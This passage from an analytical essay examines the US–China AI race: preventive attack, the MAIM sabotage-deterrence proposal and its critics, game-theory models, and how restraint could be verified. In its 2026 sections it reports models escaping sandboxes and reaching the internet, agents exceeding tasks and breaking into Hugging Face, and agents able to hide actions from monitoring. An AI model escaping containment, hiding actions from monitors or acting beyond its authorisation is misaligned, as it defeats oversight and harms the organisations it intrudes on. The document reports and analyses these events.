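Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find a preventive attack more likely from a country that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly than from one that wants to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Given the calculation above, one possible reason is that a country with AGI might expect it to make an attack more effective and retaliation less damaging, which would raise e and lower w. It would also know what AGI could do, while a country without it would have to guess. The closest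 precedent for such a monopoly is somewhat reassuring, since the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet programme.

### Would leaders believe it?

Leaders' beliefs about AI could matter more than what it can do. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point about military technology in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's study, comes to the same conclusion in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI. Attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think change will be rapid and whoever is first will stay ahead.

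Some American statements suggest that officials hold such views. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he could have been referring to markets and prestige rather than to any country losing its nuclear deterrent.

Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to fear an approaching defeat. American officials believe their country is ahead and can stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues likewise write that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. They expect policymakers with no direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss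 it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but might also leave governments unprepared for AI that escapes human control.

Exercises show that belief in a decisive lead can quickly change the advice officials receive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND games in which participants were asked how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought being first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended heavily on how much time they thought they had. Katzke and Futerman cite another war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Its players knew from the start that the technology could transform the world, so the game can show how people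 act on that belief but not whether real leaders will come to hold it.

Import AI concludes from the RAND study that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, while keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared. The dilemma is real but perhaps less severe than it sounds, because leaders who learn about AI's possible power can also learn that an attack may fail.

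A rival's expected behaviour matters too. Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that countries could tolerate a rival having superintelligence, and that the danger comes from what the rival might do with it. If the rival could guarantee that it would share the economic gains and not dominate anyone, other countries would much prefer this to risking nuclear war. It has no way to guarantee this, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described in preventive war. Delaney became more pessimistic after working through the argument and suggests greater openness about AI capabilities, but concedes that this might not always help.

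### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can use the danger of attack to prevent a reckless race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which either of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after being attacked. If each country can sabotage the other's AI projects, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so neither should try.

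The threat targets AI projects, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens whole countries. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI could endanger everyone. A government would therefore have reason to stop the project even if it was sure its rival's leaders were peaceful.

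The trigger for sabotage is an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The clearest sign of such a bid would be AI that carried out AI research without people, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. They imagine developers making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a year would bring a decade's worth of advances.

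Sabotage would begin quietly and grow more severe if the project continued:

- Spies would first find out how far the project had got.
- Insiders or hackers could then secretly damage its data, models or training runs, so that the finished AI performed badly.
- Open cyberattacks could disable the cooling systems of data centres or the power stations that supply them.
- Missiles or bombs could destroy the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
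- As a last resort, a government could threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Mazarr argues that it reverses the logic of deterrence, because nuclear peace in the Cold War came from each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate.

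| | Deterrence with second-strike forces | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the threatened act | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When a government would carry it out | After the attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What each side must leave exposed | Its cities | Its AI projects |
| What waiting for proof might cost | Little, if its weapons can survive | The last chance to stop the rival |

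The most serious difference for crisis stability is what happens when a government waits. A government with submarines at sea can wait to find out whether a warning is true, but under MAIM, a government that waits too long may no longer be able to stop its rival.

MAIM resembles a second-strike force in one respect. The hackers and missiles that would carry out the sabotage are not inside the data centres, so a country that lost its own AI project could still damage the attacker's. This reduces what either side can gain by sabotaging the other first, unless one side's AI becomes good enough to block cyberattacks or intercept missiles. MAIM is therefore likely to work worst when one country is close to superintelligence, which is when governments would most need it.

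### Credibility, thresholds and haste

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared. Mazarr later summarised the paper's objections, writing that the basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a computing project is hard to believe.

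There is also no obvious moment to attack. Progress in AI comes from many small advances, and a rival's intelligence about them is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. The threat of attack might also make a country hurry rather than slow down, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could prevent the attack.

The critics think that such a balance would be unstable because each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia. Suppose a government believes that its rival will become unstoppable between three and fifteen months from now, with every date equally likely. To have a 90 percent chance of acting in time, it must attack within about four months, although the expected date is nine months away. If better intelligence narrowed the range to between eight and ten months, it could wait a little over eight. Poor information therefore leads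 to earlier attacks, and a rival that hides its work to protect it from sabotage makes the information worse.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that espionage can reveal enough about a large project because many people work on it and its security is imperfect. They consider an intelligence recursion a usable threshold even if it isn't precisely defined, because deterrence has often worked without exact red lines. They also stress that sabotage can begin with cyberattacks, well short of bombing, so a government need not threaten full-scale war.

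Mild sabotage is a good answer to the claim that the threat to attack a rival's AI project isn't credible. Governments already hack each other, and few would expect a nuclear response to a spoiled training run. But mild sabotage may not delay a project for long enough. If it doubled the time a project needed from one year to two, it could give a rival that was just behind time to catch up, but not one that was three years behind. That rival would have to choose between stronger attacks and accepting defeat, and its threat to make stronger attacks would again be open to doubt.

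The reply is less persuasive on thresholds. AI can take over research one task at a time, and a company might truthfully say that people still made the important decisions while AI did almost everything else. Two governments could agree that fully automated research was intolerable and still disagree about whether it had begun. Such a disagreement over an ordinary red line might lead to months of diplomacy, but here one of the governments would believe it had less time than that.

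### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is meant to make attacks pointless. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. It would collect much better intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

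Resilience is the most important part of the plan. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that no attack could destroy it. He also wants society to withstand AI-enabled harm, through stronger cybersecurity, protected power and water systems, and practice in operating when those systems fail. These measures would let a country survive an attack and respond, as a second-strike force does. He thinks the most likely dangers are a series of separate incidents, such as a lethal pathogen or an AI that causes damage on its own, and a strike on a foreign data centre would do little about most of them.

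Some parts of the plan could frighten a rival. A promise not to attack is very easy to make, so under the theory of costly signalling it reveals little. Better intelligence on foreign AI would reassure a government that feared the worst, but it would also help an attacker choose targets. If both countries invest heavily to avoid falling behind, each will see the other as racing, whatever either intends.

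Resilience also makes a dangerous project harder to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable partly because an AI might escape its developers' control, and a hidden, well-defended network of data centres would protect that AI too. If Mazarr is right that change will be gradual, governments should have time to deal with an escape in other ways, but if a sudden jump is possible, his plan gives up a means of stopping the AI. He and the advocates of MAIM therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will advance.

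Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a RAND strategy that tries to depend less on any forecast. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes, and to leave leaders as many choices as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race or to slow it. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces, which could encourage aggression and escalation.

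This suits a government that doesn't know which forecast to believe. But a rival may not see the countermeasures as defensive. A system that protects American networks from AI-enabled attack is unlikely to alarm Beijing, but one that could disable Chinese forces before they acted probably would. Buying time also helps more against a slow change in the balance of power than against a sudden one.

### What the game models assume

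RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* takes its title from a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Two countries might be in this position if each gets 3 when both hold back and 1 when both race, while a country that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A government that fully trusted its rival to hold back would still race, because it would get 5 instead of 3. Reassurance would therefore be useless without some way to punish cheating.

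Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. They think racing is so dangerous that even winning alone is worse than mutual restraint. The winner would still have risked war and losing control of its AI, and whoever did control the AI might be able to seize power at home.

In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the text implies that the racer gets 2 and the other country 0, although the printed table reverses these two payoffs. With the payoffs implied by the text, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This very low threshold depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than 50 percent.

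*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China, and finds that risks which accumulate over time can create the conditions for cooperation. The first set of payoffs above shows how this might happen. Suppose that racing by either country brings a 2 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that would reduce each country's payoff by 50, and that a second racer adds no further risk. After one year the expected loss is 1, so racing alone is worth 4, still more than the 3 from mutual restraint. If the race takes three years, the expected loss is about 2.9, so racing alone is worth only 2.1, which is less than mutual restraint.

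A country will now hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. It will still race if it expects its rival to race, because the risk of catastrophe then exists either way and it gains 1 more by racing than by holding back. The shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma only for governments that believe in the danger. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at a tenth of that figure would still race, and its rival would then have to race too.

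Katzke and Futerman give another example of how a government could knowingly take such a risk. Suppose the United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that China is 20 percent likely to build one if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance no better than a loss of control, it will build the superintelligence, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance. The same government would hold back if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent and the government was convinced that the reduction was real.

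## Whether rivals can read restraint in AI development

An agreement to slow down AI helps only if each country can tell whether the other is keeping it. In 2026 American AI companies paused some of their work, and the United States and China began to discuss AI's risks. A Chinese analyst judging these acts could see many of the buildings where Americans develop AI but very little of what happened inside them.

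### What a rival can observe

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands produce most of the world's advanced AI computing power. Governments and companies can roughly estimate how much computing power a rival has because production is so concentrated and because a large project's buildings and electricity use are also detectable.

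Rivals know much less about who is using a data centre than about where it is. A company can rent chips in another country, so their location doesn't show who is using them. Better algorithms also let a developer do more with the chips it has.

Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and a country has 50,000 chips whose use outsiders can't account for. The run would take 200 days. If new algorithms cut the computing the run needs by three quarters, the same chips could finish in 50 days, and satellite images would show no change.

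Purpose is even harder to observe. Sarah Kreps writes that progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, which outsiders find difficult to assess. Rivals can learn something by buying access to the models that companies sell and testing them, but they can't do this with models that companies use only internally.

### The dead zone

In another chapter of the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two properties that are manageable only separately. Its civilian and military uses look alike, so only a close inspection could tell them apart. It is also so widely used in the economy and the armed forces that a close inspection would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Andrew Coe had described this trade-off between transparency and security in earlier work.

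Ships and aircraft fall outside the dead zone because a warship looks different from a cargo ship. A reactor can serve civilian or military ends, but nuclear technology also falls outside the zone because it belongs to a separate industry, so inspectors who visit a power plant learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. To check the purpose of an AI model, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

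They suggest regulating the weapons that contain AI instead of AI itself, and keeping those weapons visibly different from civilian products. Governments have created such differences before, often for other reasons. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s observers could tell the two apart, because the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads.

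AI tends to remove the differences between military and civilian technology. A crewless warship needs no cabins, so it might be a cargo vessel with launchers added, and new software could turn a drone that surveys crops into one that finds targets. To counter this, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading states and companies. Its members would build military AI with digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks, and would audit each other. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI, much as countries that import nuclear technology must accept safeguards.

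AI companies might have commercial reasons to join an agreement on restraint. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are large buyers of AI, so AI companies that refused to join could also lose sales if governments bought only from members.

The cartel would help most with weapons that inspectors can already find, such as missiles and ships. A watermark can prove that a system is military, but a cheater would leave it off, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a system is civilian. Armed forces also want the best commercial models. The Pentagon has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A separate line of military AI would cost more and might be worse.

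Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan works only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings only a small advantage, and the first country to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. The plan is therefore a reasonable answer to ordinary military competition, but it excludes the case of a sudden, decisive lead, which might tempt a government to attack.

### The pauses of 2026

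OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

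OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, twice as long as the pause itself, an outsider relying on the company's statements would have thought training was still suspended. A foreign intelligence service might have noticed more activity at the data centres but could not easily have told training from other work.

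A convincing act of restraint is visible and hard to undo, and anyone with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating it. None of the main acts of restraint in 2026 did well on all three criteria.

| Act | What outsiders could see | What it cost | How easily its author could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | The announcements, but not the October restart until three weeks later | Some delay, 11 days for the second pause | Very easily |
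| OpenAI's shelving of a planned release | That customers did not get the model | Sales | Very easily |
| Anthropic's pauses | Mostly what the company reported | Some delay | Very easily |
| Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause | The pledge, and then its withdrawal | Nothing until it had to be kept | Anthropic did undo it |
| Dario Amodei's call to slow down | The whole text | Little | Easily, since it bound nobody |
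| The US–China dialogue and incident channel | The announcements | Little | Either side could stop answering |

The pauses are weak evidence mainly because almost any company would have paused after a serious security failure. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that OpenAI is helping its government to seek dominance. If 90 percent of companies with that aim would pause after such a failure, and 95 percent of companies without it would too, the pause should lower the analyst's estimate only to 29 percent.

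The repairs might even worry the analyst. OpenAI used the September pause to close gaps in its defences and to cut its research systems off from the internet, which would also make its models harder to steal or sabotage. It found the gaps by having teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, try to break out. The agents discovered previously unreported software flaws, and an attacker could use such agents in the same way.

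OpenAI disclosed one of these flaws, which was in a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's developers published corrected versions. A company planning cyberattacks would have had a reason to keep the flaw secret, so the disclosure is somewhat better evidence of good intentions than the pause. But it is also weak evidence, because outsiders can't know whether a company is keeping other flaws secret.

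Shelving a release has a similar drawback. It keeps a risky model from the public, but also from foreign analysts who would have tested it. The company may still use the model internally, perhaps to speed up research. Rivals can therefore become less certain about how far the company has got.

Rivals can learn little from a promise that a company can withdraw on its own. Anthropic, for example, pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but later dropped the pledge. Before it did so, Brundage had noted in 2025 that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. A pause under such a policy may be sincere, but it does not show what the company would do in a close race.

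Amodei's call for the industry to slow down is hard to interpret for a different reason. A company at or near the front can want a slowdown because it fears the technology or because it wants to keep its position. Chinese readers may also remember that in 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. A government that already distrusts him could see the two statements as parts of one plan.

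### A company's restraint and its government's

If OpenAI stops training for 11 days, other American companies may keep training. If the second-best company is 5 days behind, it would catch up during the pause, and the country's most advanced work would be delayed by about 5 days instead of 11. A company can't promise anything on behalf of its competitors, and it can't stop its government from buying a model elsewhere.

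Foreign observers may not distinguish a company's actions from its government's. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote research on how Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst who thinks this way may mistake a company's pause for government policy and later see its return to work as a broken promise.

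The American government showed little sign of slowing that autumn. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms could rent abroad. Four days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the United States was ahead in the race and must stay there. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had already announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

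American policy could also change. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, while Donald Trump opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chip factories take years to build, so Beijing has to plan for either view prevailing in that time.

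### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. Bessent said in a speech that the channel was meant to let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

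After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but Bessent's is more specific, and neither explains what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

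Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race for better AI. His view is defensible, since two countries can compete hard and still both want people to control their weapons. For the same reason, the agreement provides almost no evidence of whether either side is holding back in development.

Even the names of the talks could cause confusion. Trump's administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the American text announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text called it an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). When an American official says that his country must win the race for superintelligence, he may mean only that American companies should sell better products. A Chinese strategist who knows the older meaning could think he means building a machine far cleverer than any person.

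The talks are more useful as a precaution than as a signal. The superpowers set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed the need for one, whereas these two governments are trying to set one up before a crisis.

### How the race looks from China

Outsiders have only fragments of evidence about Chinese views. The accounts by Mazarr and by Rendall and colleagues suggest that China does not see itself as racing to build superintelligence. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI that helps them act faster than their opponents. China could be in no hurry to build superintelligence and still compete intensely over military AI.

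Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it may buy under licence. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he attributes this to China's effort to build a domestic chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. If he is right, China is trying to become independent of American suppliers, and an observer who knew only the number of chips sold might mistake this for restraint or a loss of interest in the race.

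Both readings come largely from Americans or from official Chinese statements meant for foreign audiences. Xi's advisers could be telling him something quite different in private.

### Acts that nobody ordered

A government judging a rival's restraint usually assumes that someone chose the actions it sees. That assumption is less reliable with AI agents. In 2026, OpenAI agents collecting data on US federal government websites went beyond their assigned tasks, according to a Russian-language article by The Insider. Other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

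Those federal websites belonged to OpenAI's own government, which could ask the company what had happened. If the same agents had entered a Chinese ministry's systems during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company that also works for the Pentagon. It would have had to decide whether this was an accident, espionage or the first step of an attack.

RAND tested how much this judgment matters with an exercise that Predd and colleagues ran four times. Participants played senior American officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Some blamed China, some terrorists and some a rogue AI, and they favoured very different responses as a result. These responses were incompatible, because a threat that might deter China would have no effect on a program that no government controls, and it could lose the United States the help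 of a country facing the same attack. The exercise does not show how often real officials would blame the wrong party, but it does show why they would want to find out quickly who or what was responsible.

A government could use the new incident channel to explain that an intrusion was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Records of what the agents did would be more persuasive. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other government ordered the intrusion. If a company can produce convincing records after 90 percent of accidents, and a government could forge them after 20 percent of ordered attacks, receiving such records should lower the victim's estimate that the intrusion was ordered to 18 percent.

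Companies may not have complete records to hand over. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that agents could have exploited a weakness in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though neither organisation has verified this. Sharing detailed logs would also show a foreign government how the company monitors its agents.

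Each time an AI agent really does exceed its orders, attackers can more believably claim that an attack they ordered was also an accident. Karl Mueller points out in the RAND collection that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. He considers better tools for tracing attacks unequivocally desirable because they don't threaten anybody.

### Making restraint easier to verify

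Brundage mainly proposes accounting for computing power. If a country showed inspectors how it had used most of its chips, only a small amount of "dark compute" would remain unaccounted for. Chips perform a limited number of calculations a second, so a country with little dark compute could not secretly train a very large model. Brundage would model the system on nuclear and chemical inspections, which seems to contradict Vaynman and Volpe. But counting calculations reveals less than reading algorithms. It could show only that a large training run did not happen, not what a permitted model was for.

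The method also has to account for better algorithms, which made the 50,000 unexplained chips in the earlier example four times as dangerous. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the amount of dark compute they tolerated, or the agreement would gradually stop limiting anything. A separate Chinese chip industry would make the world's supply harder to track. Governments can already estimate roughly how many chips a rival has, but they have no agreed system for verifying how the rival uses them.

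Hardware guarantees would go further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small security processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a case that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could confirm that the chip had followed agreed rules without revealing everything it had computed.

Each country would worry that the other had hidden a back door in the chip's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the chip would shut down if the two processors' outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. They also want inspectors in the factories and detailed examination of a random sample of devices.

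With a sample of one device in 1,000, an attacker who slipped in 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63 percent chance of getting caught at this stage, and one who slipped in 100 would have only a 10 percent chance. Large-scale cheating in training needs many compromised chips, so sampling could help deter it, but a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a finished model. The plan has other layers of defence against theft, such as tamper-evident packaging and chip tracking.

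Some of the components exist in commercial products, but companies did not build them to withstand a hostile government. Older chips without the guarantees would remain in use for years, and a country could stockpile them. A mechanism that lets foreigners restrict a country's chips could also become a weapon, so the country that most needed reassurance might refuse to install it.

If the United States gained a large lead anyway, Patell and Guest write, it would need to convince other countries that it would not use the lead to threaten their survival. It would face the same commitment problem as any rising state, and a later president might have different aims. Public opinion would do little to make the promise credible, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

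However, the promise does not have to be fully convincing to prevent an attack. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can make any country dominant, an 80 percent chance that the dominant country would then be the United States, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use its power against China. The chance of all three is 24 percent. In the earlier example of covert sabotage, attacking was worthwhile above 17 percent. If American restraint lowered the chance of hostile use from 60 percent to 40, the combined chance would fall to 16 percent, and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile.

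If Beijing were certain of the first two points, the same reassurance would leave a 40 percent chance of attack by a dominant America, far above the threshold. Patell and Guest accept that restraint is hardest to make credible in this case. They look for acts that would make a lead difficult or impossible to exploit, so that restraint would not depend on a future president's good intentions. The strongest versions rely on technology that does not exist. Simpler steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, could begin sooner, but the same government could later change those instructions.

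Mueller adds that rivals will believe actions more than words, and that a bad reputation changes slowly. He advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump instead repeated his slogan, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A country that is behind could conclude from this that it has a lot to lose.

### Would faster progress be safer?

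Kreps expects the uncertain years before AGI to be the most dangerous and favors shortening them. If AI advanced quickly, and governments could follow its progress through published tests and the size of training runs, they would have fewer years to misjudge each other. Once AGI arrived, rivals could use compatible simulations to work out how each would interpret a blockade or a military alert.

Brundage thinks speed itself creates danger. Companies that used to spend months checking a finished model before release now often give outside testers days or weeks. They are also years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state hackers, but they expect to build very capable systems much sooner. He worries that governments will rely on automated systems that can react to each other and start a war before anyone understands what is happening.

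Their disagreement depends partly on how much faster progress would raise the yearly risk of war. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years with a 1 percent chance of war each year, the total risk is about 18 percent. If faster progress cut the period to five years without changing the yearly risk, the total would fall to about 5 percent. But if it also raised the yearly risk to 4 percent, the total would again be about 18 percent. Kreps does not estimate either figure, and nobody has the data to do so.

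Their forecasts also differ. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, little of the uncertain period is left to shorten, and governments have little time to build the means of observing each other that Kreps's argument requires.

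Kreps acknowledges that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it. A fast race makes this dilemma worse because a few months of secrecy can hide a much larger advance. It also turns gradual shifts in power, which states can bargain over, into sudden ones that they may fight to prevent. The benefit she describes comes mostly from rivals seeing each other's progress, which they could do without going faster.
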